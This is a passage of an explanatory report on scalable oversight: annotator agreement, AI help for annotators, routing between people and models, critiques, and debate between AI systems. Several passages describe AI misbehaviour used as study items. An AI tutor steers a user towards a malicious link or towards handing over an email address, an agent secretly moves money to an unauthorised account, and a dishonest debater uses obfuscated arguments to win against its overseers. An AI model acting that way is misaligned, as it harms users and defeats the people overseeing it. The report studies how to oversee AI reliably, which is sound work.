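Agreement varies just as much in ratings of emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had two annotators from a university counselling programme rate 60 GPT-5.6 responses to people who had described their troubles on Reddit. The annotators judged how far each response soothed the person, reframed the situation, or endorsed the person's own account of what had happened and who was to blame. Kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. The last figure is very imprecise because there were so few responses (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64).

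The counsellors still noticed things that other people missed. Ninety-four US adults without clinical training rated responses from the same pool, with about three people rating each response. Their majority vote found only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both counsellors had marked. They also found responses written as a friend about as helpful as those written as a therapist, although the friend's responses endorsed more. Training a chatbot on such preferences would not discourage it from endorsing a user's one-sided account.

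That comparison leaves out the cases on which the counsellors disagreed, where the advantage of expertise is less clear. For endorsing, the untrained raters' average score agreed with the counsellors' average at 0.41, about as well as the two counsellors agreed with each other. This doesn't show that the two groups are equally skilled, because averages contain less random error than single ratings. For soothing, the untrained raters' average agreed with the counsellors' average at 0.53, well below the 0.80 agreement between the two counsellors.

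More experts can make an average steadier. If single ratings correlate at r, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of n ratings:

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If we treat kappa as a correlation, the average of six counsellors' ratings for endorsing would have a reliability of 6 × 0.40 / (1 + 5 × 0.40) = 0.80, about the same as one counsellor's rating for soothing. Averaging helps if the counsellors differ because each sometimes misses things. If they differ because only half of them count sympathy as endorsement, the average would be stable but would mix two definitions.

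### Facts, standards and missing information

Before paying for more expert opinions, the developer should find out what the experts disagree about. It can ask each expert what would change their mind. The answer may be a calculation, a source, a definition, or a detail about the case.

Adjudication works best on disputes about facts. One HLE question about a protein bound to a lipid had no solution because it used the wrong molecular masses. The auditors corrected them and found that the lipid's mass matched cardiolipin, a fat found in cell membranes. Anyone can check this by redoing the calculation. The adjudicator should see each expert's working, preferably without knowing whose it is, because otherwise the adjudicator may side with the more senior expert even when that expert is wrong. Even then, adjudication can't correct a false belief that the whole field shares.

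Another question concerned metal fatigue. The calculation requires a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key used ten million, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* notes that one million is equally standard. An adjudicator can pick one, but another competent engineer would still choose the other. Stating the number in the question resolves the disagreement with very little effort. Clearer criteria could also specify for counsellors whether "that sounds unfair" counts as endorsing a user's account.

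Auditors can mistake a difference in standards for an error. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. One HLE question asked what share of proposals the target would accept if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was less than all of them, because computer chips produce slightly different numbers in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to all of them, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who measured the rate on real hardware might well prefer the original. Changing the key doesn't resolve this, because the question still doesn't specify theory or practice.

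Neither an adjudicator nor better criteria can supply missing information. Whether an answer about a painkiller should mention a dangerous interaction may depend on what else the patient takes. If the patient didn't say, each physician has to assume something, and a larger panel only shows which assumption is most common. The developer should provide the patient's record if it can, or let physicians answer "cannot tell" and name what they would need. Similarly, Zhai and colleagues recorded the source of the uncertainty for their 689 uncertain questions and the kind of specialist who might resolve it. They had classed many of these questions as uncertain because the subject lacked firm standards for verification, so the number doesn't measure how often experts tried and failed to agree.

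### When no expert covers the whole question

Some questions need knowledge from several fields, and a specialist may only be able to rule out an answer, as when a cardiologist excludes heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* estimates accuracy from such exclusions.

Suppose every question has K options, only one of them right, and a different specialist is responsible for each option. For each question, the developer picks one specialist at random and asks whether their option is the answer. A "yes" gives an ordinary reference label. A "no" rules out one wrong option, and because the choice of specialist is random, each of the K − 1 wrong options is equally likely to be ruled out.

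The system never picks a ruled-out option when it is right. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that the specialist ruled out that particular one is 1/(K − 1). Therefore:

rate of picking the ruled-out option = (1 − accuracy) / (K − 1)

Rearranging gives the estimate:

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × rate of picking the ruled-out option

Suppose 625 patients each have five possible diagnoses, one from each of five specialties. The right diagnosis will fall within a randomly chosen specialist's field about one time in five, so the developer should expect 125 confirmations and 500 exclusions. If the system chose the ruled-out diagnosis for 40 of those 500 patients, or 8%, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.08, or 68%.

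The estimate is less precise than one from 500 ordinary reference labels, with a standard error of 4.9 percentage points instead of 2.1. Matching the precision of the ordinary labels would take 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy times as many exclusions, which here is about 5.4 times, or 2,700. The developer can also use the 125 confirmations, which contain slightly more information than the 500 exclusions. Combining the two estimates, weighted by precision, lowers the standard error to 3.2 points.

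If specialists can confirm or reject their own diagnosis, a developer testing a single system does better to send each case to the specialist responsible for the diagnosis the system chose. Each reply then shows directly whether the system was right, and 625 replies give a standard error of 1.9 points. Random exclusions are more useful for comparing many systems, because the developer can reuse them without going back to the specialists. The paper uses them to choose between designs for an AI agent, and reports that this improved the agent's performance.

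The method depends on specialists not choosing which diagnoses to rule out. If they do choose, they will probably start with the obviously wrong options, which the system rarely picks. Suppose they rule out the tempting diagnoses behind the system's errors only half as often as they should. The system then picks a ruled-out diagnosis in 4% of cases instead of 8%, and its estimated accuracy rises from 68% to 84%. Specialists who decline to answer difficult cases can cause the same problem.

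The formula also assumes that every exclusion is correct. Suppose 5% of them mistakenly rule out the right diagnosis. Because the system picks the right diagnosis 68% of the time, these mistakes add 3.4 percentage points to the rate at which it picks an excluded diagnosis. The other 95% of exclusions contribute 7.6 points, so the rate is 11% and the estimated accuracy falls to 56%. A perfect system would appear to be 80% accurate, though it would still score 95% against ordinary answer keys if 5% of them were wrong. To correct the estimate, the developer would have to know how often the specialists err, and measuring that requires cases with known answers.

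Most work that spans several fields doesn't come as a list of options with a specialist for each. A developer can still ask specialists to check their own part for faults, but some faults come from how the parts fit together. For example, a statistician may approve an AI-written plan for a clinical trial whose calculations assume that patients will keep taking a drug for two years. A cardiologist who knows that most patients stop after six months may approve the same plan without realising that the calculations assume otherwise.

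## Giving annotators AI help on work they cannot judge alone

If the statistician and the cardiologist both approve the flawed trial plan, a developer could give each of them an AI assistant that explains the other's field, suggests answers or points out faults. Such an assistant is most useful when it knows more than the annotator, but then the annotator often can't tell when it is wrong. Researchers call it overreliance when people accept a suggestion that their own checking should have led them to reject.

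### Testing help where experts know the answers

Researchers can use a design called sandwiching to test whether an assistant helps. They choose a task that the AI system does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to answer correctly with the system's help, and researchers use the experts' answers only to score the results. The non-experts represent future reviewers of systems that outperform everyone.

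Anthropic followed this general plan in a 2022 trial. People who chatted with an unreliable assistant scored higher than the assistant did alone and higher than they did without help. The two tests were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY, which asks about long stories and was given with a time limit.

However, a person and an AI can together outscore either one alone even if the person catches none of the AI's mistakes. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the AI is right on 60% of both the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the AI on the rest, they score 72% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60). The 12-point gain over the AI alone comes from questions that the person already knew and the AI got wrong (0.30 × 0.40). The gain would disappear with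 a stronger model that correctly answered every question the person knows.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the trial's data and found signs that participants simply deferred to the assistant on MMLU. Participants sent it an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If participants had been catching mistakes by cross-examining the assistant, longer conversations should have made their answers more accurate. But people also talk for longer about hard questions, which they are more likely to get wrong, so the pattern doesn't prove deference. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference to accuracy, and participants beat the assistant there too, so deference may explain only part of the trial's result.

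### Chatting with a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), and each had two answer options.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, first alone and then after chatting with an OpenAI model. They weren't allowed to look anything up, and they knew the model was usually but not always right. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% alone to 71% after the chat, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the answers the model gave the researchers.

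The model had got one of each participant's questions wrong. Participants answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly, or 38%. Their overall score implies that they missed about 100 of the 576 questions the model had got right, so they lost more right answers than they gained. In 20 of the 72, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the chat, so the participant didn't have to correct it. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from several replies, so a model that made consistent mistakes would have been harder to catch.

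Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests showed no overall benefit. When the model was wrong, though, the people who had seen both sides were more accurate. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but it is consistent with their finding that seeing both sides made people move less towards the model's answer. This caution also made the probabilities they gave slightly less accurate overall. Debate between AI systems extends this idea.

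### Researching an answer the AI has already given

The second experiment gave people web access and more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers at least $840 each to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants recorded a first guess, read a long answer from GPT-4, and researched it online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of AI-written questions to look into.

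The group with the list got 73% of the questions right and the group without it got 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The suggestions were part of the problem, since experts judged only about 40% of them likely to help. Ten people who did their own research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%, though a group that small gives only a rough estimate.

The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong, without making people more accurate than GPT-4. Confidence in wrong answers also rose among participants who were offered $15 for every question they got right.

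Honest checking can increase confidence in a wrong answer. Suppose right answers contain only true claims, while wrong ones contain nine true claims and one false one. A person who is 75% confident in a wrong answer and checks three of its claims at random will find all three true 70% of the time, and should then become about 81% confident. The other 30% of the time, they will find the false claim and should reject the answer. Their confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall to about 57% on average (0.70 × 81%).

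The average rise in the experiment suggests that participants misjudged the evidence they found. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. People who don't know a field may also misread its sources. Asking participants for a first guess before showing them the AI's answer, a common safeguard, wasn't enough to prevent these misjudgements.

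In the version published at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, Recchia and colleagues say their results apply only to the simple methods they tested. The models also date from 2023. The experiments show that giving people an assistant, time and money isn't enough to make AI help work, but they don't show that such help must fail.

### Choosing between the person and the model

A developer can keep the model from influencing annotators by having people and the model answer separately, then choosing one of the two answers for each item. This is called routing, and it can help only if people and the model make different mistakes and the developer can tell which answer to trust.

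*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing with 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions covered expert knowledge, fact-finding, long texts and whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. More than 420 people without specialist expertise took part, and at least three answered each question. The model was GPT-5-mini, which is well behind the best models of late 2026.

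The researchers dropped one source because the model scored 98% on it, and used some of the other questions to tune their method. On the remaining 952 questions, the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time and the model was right 68.9% of the time. The best combination of the two was right 69.3% of the time, a gain of about four questions over the model alone, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

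People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect choice between them would have been right on only about 78%. The routing methods missed most of those questions and kept the model's answer on about 93% to 99% of all questions. They sent a question to people when the model's reported confidence was low, and some versions also required the people to be confident enough. But the model's confidence was often high when it was wrong. On the deception questions, it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so it didn't help identify which questions to send to people.

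A question's subject may be a better guide to whether a person or the model should judge it. In one set of deception questions, people noticed when an AI tutor was steering a user towards handing over a researcher's email address, while the model noticed suspicious links. A developer could send the first kind of case to people and the second to the model, but would need to confirm the pattern on new questions because it comes from a small number of them.

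In a follow-up study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected labels from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans, deceptive answers and factual questions. Groups of three people voting together were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. People were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, more than in the earlier study. Choosing the correct answer whenever either people or Sonnet had it would therefore have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The researchers deliberately left out tasks on which a screening model scored 70% or more, so these figures don't show how often people can correct a current model in ordinary use.

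People's mistakes were also less correlated with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's mistakes were with those of Google's Gemini (0.60), so adding people offered more new information than adding the second model. But in practice, routing made little use of this information. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model, whichever was more accurate.

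### A case where routing worked

Routing by confidence has worked for fact-checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. An AI checker used web search to judge whether each sentence was accurate. The checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people.

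The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. When confidence was 62% or lower, they used the people's verdict instead. This applied to 280 of the 1,918 sentences, on which the checker was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. The switch raised accuracy across the whole set by 1.6 points, to 89.3%.

The method worked because the checker's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well, and because people's accuracy fell less than the checker's on sentences that were difficult for the checker. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain is probably slightly overstated, although a range of other thresholds also produced gains. A developer should choose the threshold on one set of items and test it on another.

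### Showing the AI's suggestions

When an item is routed to a person, the developer can still show them the model's likely answers. Xu and colleagues did this for the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. Participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Majority-vote accuracy rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

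Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. When the model's answer was right, seeing its suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model was right on only 46 of the 122 test questions, but those 46 questions accounted for about two thirds of the overall gain.

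Participants adopted the suggestion in 61% of cases where the model was wrong, which Xu and colleagues treat as evidence of overreliance. But some people would have given the same wrong answer without help, and accuracy on these questions didn't fall. The experiment shows that the suggestions rarely helped people correct the model, but not that they made people worse at correcting it.

The follow-up found stronger signs of harm. Shi and colleagues showed people three suggested answers in random order, without the model's confidence, hoping to reduce deference. Groups of three corrected 36.7% of Sonnet's mistakes without help but only 20.6% with the suggestions. On a test of spotting dishonest answers, when the model's top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time. Groups also recognised 81.2% of unsafe plans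 with the suggestions, compared with 89.7% without them.

Shi and colleagues can't confirm that they randomly assigned people to work with or without help, so differences between the participants may explain some of the result. They also describe a mistake that other researchers could easily repeat. On one test, their early data had about seven labels per question from unassisted people but only about three from assisted people. Larger groups vote more accurately, so the unassisted group looked better than it should have, which reversed the apparent effect of the help. They removed the extra labels before drawing their conclusions.

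The information an assistant shows may matter more than whether people have an assistant at all. Jain and colleagues tested nine versions of their fact-checking assistant on sentences that the AI checker was unsure about. The best version showed search results and quotations from web pages, but not the checker's reasoning or verdict. When the checker was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the checker was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be chance. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the checker was right but lowered it when the checker was wrong.

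Routing with evidence reached 91.3% accuracy across all the sentences, compared with 89.3% for routing alone. The labels without evidence came from an earlier round, before many participants had practised the task, so practice may explain part of the difference. In a later round, after more practice, evidence no longer improved accuracy, and showing the checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate than having no help. A developer therefore can't assume that an assistant that helps annotators in one test will keep helping them.

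### Splitting the work into parts

Another way to avoid showing people a complete answer is to have them answer only the parts the model is unsure about. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each hard question into smaller tasks, about nine on average, and answer each one. People had to answer the tasks where the model's confidence was below 80%, and could change its other answers. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

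AI help suited questions that chain several facts together. For example, to name a politician who took up a post in the same year as two other events, someone can look up each event separately. On 20 such questions, people working with the model got 55% right, compared with 45% for people working alone and 30% for the model alone.

On questions about long stories, the method scored 62.5%, against 37.5% for people alone. This improvement came from replacing people's answers with the model's rather than from helping people, because the model sent almost none of these parts to people and scored the same 62.5% without the method.

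The method got all 17 yes-or-no questions about deception wrong, which is worse than guessing and suggests that its final answers often didn't address the question. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model divided the conversation into ten tasks about gardening, such as removing weeds and deterring cats, none of which involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 tasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered all of them confidently and sent none to people.

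Shi and colleagues changed the method to make the model state the overall goal and explain how each part related to it. Accuracy across all items was 64.5%, compared with 62.5% without help, but people corrected 21.8% of Gemini's mistakes instead of 36.2%. On one test of cultural knowledge, the model had already answered 96% of the parts, so most people were reviewing its work again rather than contributing their own.

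Splitting a task also doesn't help when the problem is in how the parts fit together, as in the clinical trial plan. A developer should check that every list of parts includes the question the annotator is supposed to answer, and that at least one person sees the whole item.

### Critiques and invented faults

An assistant can also write a critique, which points out specific possible faults for the annotator to check and leaves the verdict to them. If a critique flags the year an answer gives for Ramaphosa taking office as wrong, even Paul, who rarely looks anything up, only has to check one date.

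*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Saunders and colleagues showed people AI-written critiques of summaries in 2022, they found about 50% more flaws than they did alone. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. It did better than individual people, but Jain and colleagues note that people working with it did no better than the model alone.

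McAleese and colleagues also described a trade-off in which a critic that reports more faults also tends to invent more. Invented faults can cancel out the benefit of finding real ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers contain a serious error. The critic reports the error in 80 of them, but also invents a fault in 180 of the 900 good answers. An annotator who believed every critique would reject those 180 good answers and approve 20 bad ones. That makes 200 wrong verdicts, compared with 100 if the annotator had accepted every answer without reading it.

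A more careful annotator, who believes nine in ten of the real faults and dismisses nine in ten of the invented ones, would reject 18 good answers and approve 28 bad ones. That is 46 wrong verdicts, less than half as many as accepting everything. Now suppose the chatbot improves until only 10 answers in 1,000 contain an error, while the critic and the annotator stay the same. The annotator would reject about 20 good answers and approve about 3 bad ones. These 23 wrong verdicts are more than twice the 10 from accepting everything. A useful critic can therefore become harmful just because the model it reviews makes fewer mistakes. The developer may still want to use it if missing an error does far more harm than rejecting a good answer.

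To measure invented faults, researchers need to know the real ones. *FindTheFlaws* provides five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, in which experts have confirmed that a solution is correct or identified its errors. Researchers can use them to check whether a critic found the actual error, whereas most earlier tests scored only the final verdict. An annotator who rejects a wrong answer because of an invented fault is right only by luck, and may reject a good answer next time for the same reason. In 2025, the best models were still worse than experts on some of the datasets, so developers had reason to have an expert check the critiques on those tasks.

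### Does the help beat accepting the AI's answer?

Studies often compare people who have AI help with people who don't. A developer should also compare them with the AI alone, because accepting its answers costs nothing. People do better than the AI only if they correct more of its mistakes than they introduce:

share of items the AI gets wrong × share of those that people correct > share it gets right × share of those that people get wrong

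To improve on an AI that is right 75% of the time, people have to correct its wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they change its right ones to wrong. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to be more than 19. The table makes this comparison for the experiments. Some of its figures are calculated from other results the studies report.

| Study and type of help | AI wrong, people right | AI right, people wrong | People's accuracy | AI's accuracy |
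|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues: chat | 38% | 18% | 71% | 75% |
| Xu and colleagues: two suggestions, hard items | 25% | 39% | 38.3% | 37.7% |
| Shi and colleagues: no help, compared with Sonnet | 37% | 24% | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Shi and colleagues: three suggestions from Sonnet | 21% | 16% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Shi and colleagues: no help, compared with Gemini | 36% | 22% | 62.5% | 63.4% |
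| Shi and colleagues: task split by Gemini | 22% | 11% | 64.5% | 63.4% |
| Jain and colleagues: evidence only, hard items | 64% | 21% | 73.3% | 60.5% |

Showing people evidence for the fact-checking items was the only kind of help that let them beat the AI by a wide margin. Splitting tasks with Gemini let them beat it by about a point, but they corrected fewer of its mistakes than they did without help. Their overall accuracy rose because they changed half as many right answers to wrong ones. A developer who looked only at the overall score would think that the help had improved oversight. Training a model on the labels people produced with this help would reward more of the AI's mistakes than training on labels from unassisted people.

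The developer needs to measure annotators' accuracy separately on items that the AI gets wrong. Estimating a correction rate of around 40% with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 100 such items. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a random sample would need about 2,000 items with reference labels to include that many. It is cheaper to collect extra items that the AI is known to get wrong, then weight annotators' accuracy on its right and wrong answers by how often each occurs in normal use. If annotators correct 40% of the AI's mistakes and change 1% of its right answers to wrong ones, they score about 96% and the help is worthwhile. If they change 3% of its right answers to wrong ones, they score about 94%, and the developer would do better to accept the AI's answers.

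However, adding wrong answers can distort the test. Annotators who find that half of the AI's answers are wrong will probably become more suspicious than in their normal work, where it is nearly always right. The developer can avoid this by spreading the added items thinly through several weeks of ordinary work.

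## Letting people judge debates between AI systems

When an AI assistant gives a wrong answer, the annotator often has nothing to compare it with. A debate rewards a second AI system for finding the error. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems whose answers rely on knowledge the human judge lacks.

In a debate, two AI systems receive the same question and defend different answers. They take turns and can respond to each other's arguments. A judge then reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. If developers are training the systems, they reward the winner. In many versions, a proposer answers the question and a critic looks for faults in the answer. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to accept it.

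Debate could make judging less work because the judge settles a narrow dispute instead of evaluating the whole task. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. A critic of the flawed trial plan could quote its assumption that patients will take the drug for two years, alongside a record showing that most patients in an earlier trial stopped after six months. The judge then only has to compare two numbers. If the proposer replies that the new tablets have milder side effects, the dispute narrows to whether there is evidence for that.

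### How little a judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of a debate a judge must read. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) the judge must look up in the question and the transcript to reach the right verdict, provided the honest side argues as well as possible.

The saving comes from a technique called cross-examination. The proposer writes out every step of its calculation, and the critic either accepts the result or names one step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, so an honest critic can always find one. If every step is right, a dishonest critic has nothing to point to. The judge therefore checks only the named step. When each step combines two earlier values, the judge reads the step's number,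 its result and its two inputs:

bits read ≤ log₂(number of steps) + 3

A calculation with a million steps requires about 23 bits, and doubling its length adds only one more.

The main theorem, proved by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, extends this to every problem that debate can settle efficiently. These problems form a class called PSPACE/poly, which roughly means that a computer could solve them with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. The theorem shows that these are exactly the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

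For an input of a million bits, the judge must read at least about 20 bits to settle any question whose answer depends on the whole input, since 20 yes-or-no readings can lead to only about a million places. The maximum depends on how much work it would take to check the debate in full. If that work grows with the square of the input's length, the maximum is 43 bits, and if it grows with the cube, it is 63. Both are tiny compared with the transcript, which may run to millions of steps.

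The theorem assumes that the judge is always right about what it checks. Random errors are a minor problem, because a developer can ask nine people about the one disputed step. Systematic errors are much worse. Suppose people wrongly reject one correct step in 10,000. In a calculation with a million correct steps, a dishonest critic could then win the debate by disputing any one of about 100 steps.

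The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater could exploit this with an obfuscated argument, in which the opponent can only guess where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different protocol in 2025 to reduce this problem. Cross-examination is also hard to apply to the fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe, because an argument about whether an AI system is safe to release may not break into steps that each have a definite right answer.

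### What happens when people judge

Early experiments with human judges usually hid some of the evidence from them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges answered questions about a text they couldn't see, while the debaters could quote from it. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. In most of the debates they got wrong, the debater with the right answer had argued poorly, often by choosing the wrong quotations.

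Consultancy failed for a different reason. In 52% of the consultancy mistakes in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Debate judges often made mistakes by stopping too early, which a developer could prevent by requiring one more round.

These results show that an opponent can bring out evidence that a single adviser would leave out. They are weaker evidence on whether people can judge an argument when nothing is hidden but the subject is beyond their expertise. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about ten scientific and technical subjects, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for early research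 into them.

Participants chose one of two statements and rated their confidence. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each writing three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Nobody judged more than one debate. Other participants questioned a single consultant, answered a question related to the one debated, or discussed the debate with other people or with AI models. The five experiments had 507 participants in total.

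| What the judges did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then voted | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Each consultant defended a statement whether or not it was true, so the consultancy result is what we would expect if judges mostly believed what they were told. The two voting results come from regrouping the answers of people in the debate and discussion experiments. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% after people had read the debate and 62.2% after they had discussed it.

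The gain from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant but probably overstates the effect of debate. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 after. The initial accuracy was probably below 50% by chance, since human judges averaged 48.5% before the debates across the experiments. On a second guess, accuracy would tend to move back towards 50% even if people learned nothing, which could account for about half the gain.

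With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%, so this group's results alone don't show that judges did better than guessing. Results from the people who later discussed a debate strengthen the case. Reading the debate raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion, and when Carro and colleagues pooled the two groups, 61.3% of judgments were right.

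### How far this is from reliable

If every judge had a 57.6% chance of being right on every item, a majority vote would need about 70 independent judges to be right 90% of the time. Each judge would read up to 600 words, which takes two and a half minutes at 240 words a minute, so the panel could spend almost three hours reading in total. Debate saves each judge time, but the developer might do better to pay one expert for an hour.

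Real judges also make some of the same errors, since they all read the same two arguments. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier examples, even an unlimited panel is equivalent to only five independent judges, who would be right about 64% of the time.

Confidence helps identify the better judgments. In the pooled data, judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75.0% of the time. But only 27.6% of judgments met that threshold, so a developer would pay for between three and four judgments for each one it kept. The discarded judgments probably include most of those on the hardest debates, which the developer most needs to settle.

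The experiment is also easier than the work debate is meant for, because its questions concern single facts rather than long chains of reasoning. Carro and colleagues took the true statements from reliable sources, but no subject experts checked them, so some answers counted as mistakes may have been correct.

### AI judges and the value of a critique

Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges, with mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop that is almost certainly too large to be due to chance.

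Debate improved the human judges' accuracy more than the AI models' accuracy. But Sonnet was still right far more often than the human judges after the debate, although the paper's title suggests that people are better judges. The models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so debate had less room to raise their accuracy and more room to lower it. When the researchers instructed models to start from either a true or a false belief, which brought their initial accuracy close to 50%, debate helped some of them but not Sonnet.

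Debate seems to help an AI judge when the critic knows something the judge doesn't and the judge checks it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, and the critic could agree or disagree with it, so neither had to defend something it had judged false. A weaker model then decided whether the answer was right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

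The table shows how much debate improved the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score averages two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by accepting every answer.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
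| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge checked the answer much less often once a critic had responded, summarising the disagreement instead. Because these two differences occurred together, the experiment can't show which matters more. The pairings that improved also contained the most capable models, which could also explain the gains, and five pairings are too few to separate these explanations. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points.

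An older experiment also found that judges failed to make use of good objections. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 logic problems that its strongest AI judge got wrong after a debate. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

For the three successful pairings, debate lowered the false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed how often judges rejected correct answers. Reducing false positives is more useful for training, because a false positive rewards the model for a mistake. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rounds made no measurable difference, so a developer can get most of the gain from an answer, one critique and a verdict.

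A developer can test both conditions before paying for debates. On items with known answers, it can compare the critic's verdicts with those the judge gives unaided, then see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The same test makes sense for human judges, though Elasky and colleagues didn't use any. Paul might well accept a critique without looking up the date, just as he accepted the polished answer.

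The debaters could also work together to find the source of their disagreement. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models identify the premise or step they disagreed about, with each free to adopt the other's answer. On questions from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and a similar test, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. But if both models settle on a wrong answer, the judge hears no objection to it. The method assumes that the models are trying to find the truth, so it offers little protection against a model that isn't.

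### Training with debate

Elasky and colleagues measured how well judges label answers from models that were not being trained. During training, the proposer and the critic learn which arguments win, and this could make debate either more useful or easier to exploit.

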